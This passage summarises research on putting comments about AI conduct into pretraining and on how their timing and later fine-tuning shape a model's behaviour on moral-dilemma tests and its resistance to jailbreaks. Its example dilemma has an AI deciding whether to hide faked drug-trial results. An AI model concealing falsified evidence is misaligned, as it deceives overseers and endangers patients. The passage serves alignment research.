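The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. In one, an AI discovers faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The model trained on the comments throughout did 19 percentage points better at avoiding the risky choice than the one trained on them late. With smaller models and less pretraining, the difference was only about 4 points. Training on the comments late gave no improvement over never training on them.

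The improvement also depended on SFT, and it shrank when the SFT answers didn't match the voice of the comments. Minder and colleagues explain that post-training has to "bind" the assistant to the character from pretraining. If so, it makes little sense to ask what share of the behaviour each stage contributed, just as it makes little sense to ask how much of a fire is due to the fuel and how much to the spark.

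The importance of starting early is less certain. Tice and colleagues got most of their improvement from documents they added only at the end of base training. Their documents described AI systems in situations much like those in the test, while Minder and colleagues' comments were about ordinary web pages. Perhaps a model can learn late how an AI should act in a particular kind of situation but needs longer to pick up general values from scattered remarks.

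Minder and colleagues' own jailbreak results suggest the opposite. All the models trained on the comments resisted jailbreaks better than those that weren't, and including the comments only near the end of training worked at least as well as including them throughout.
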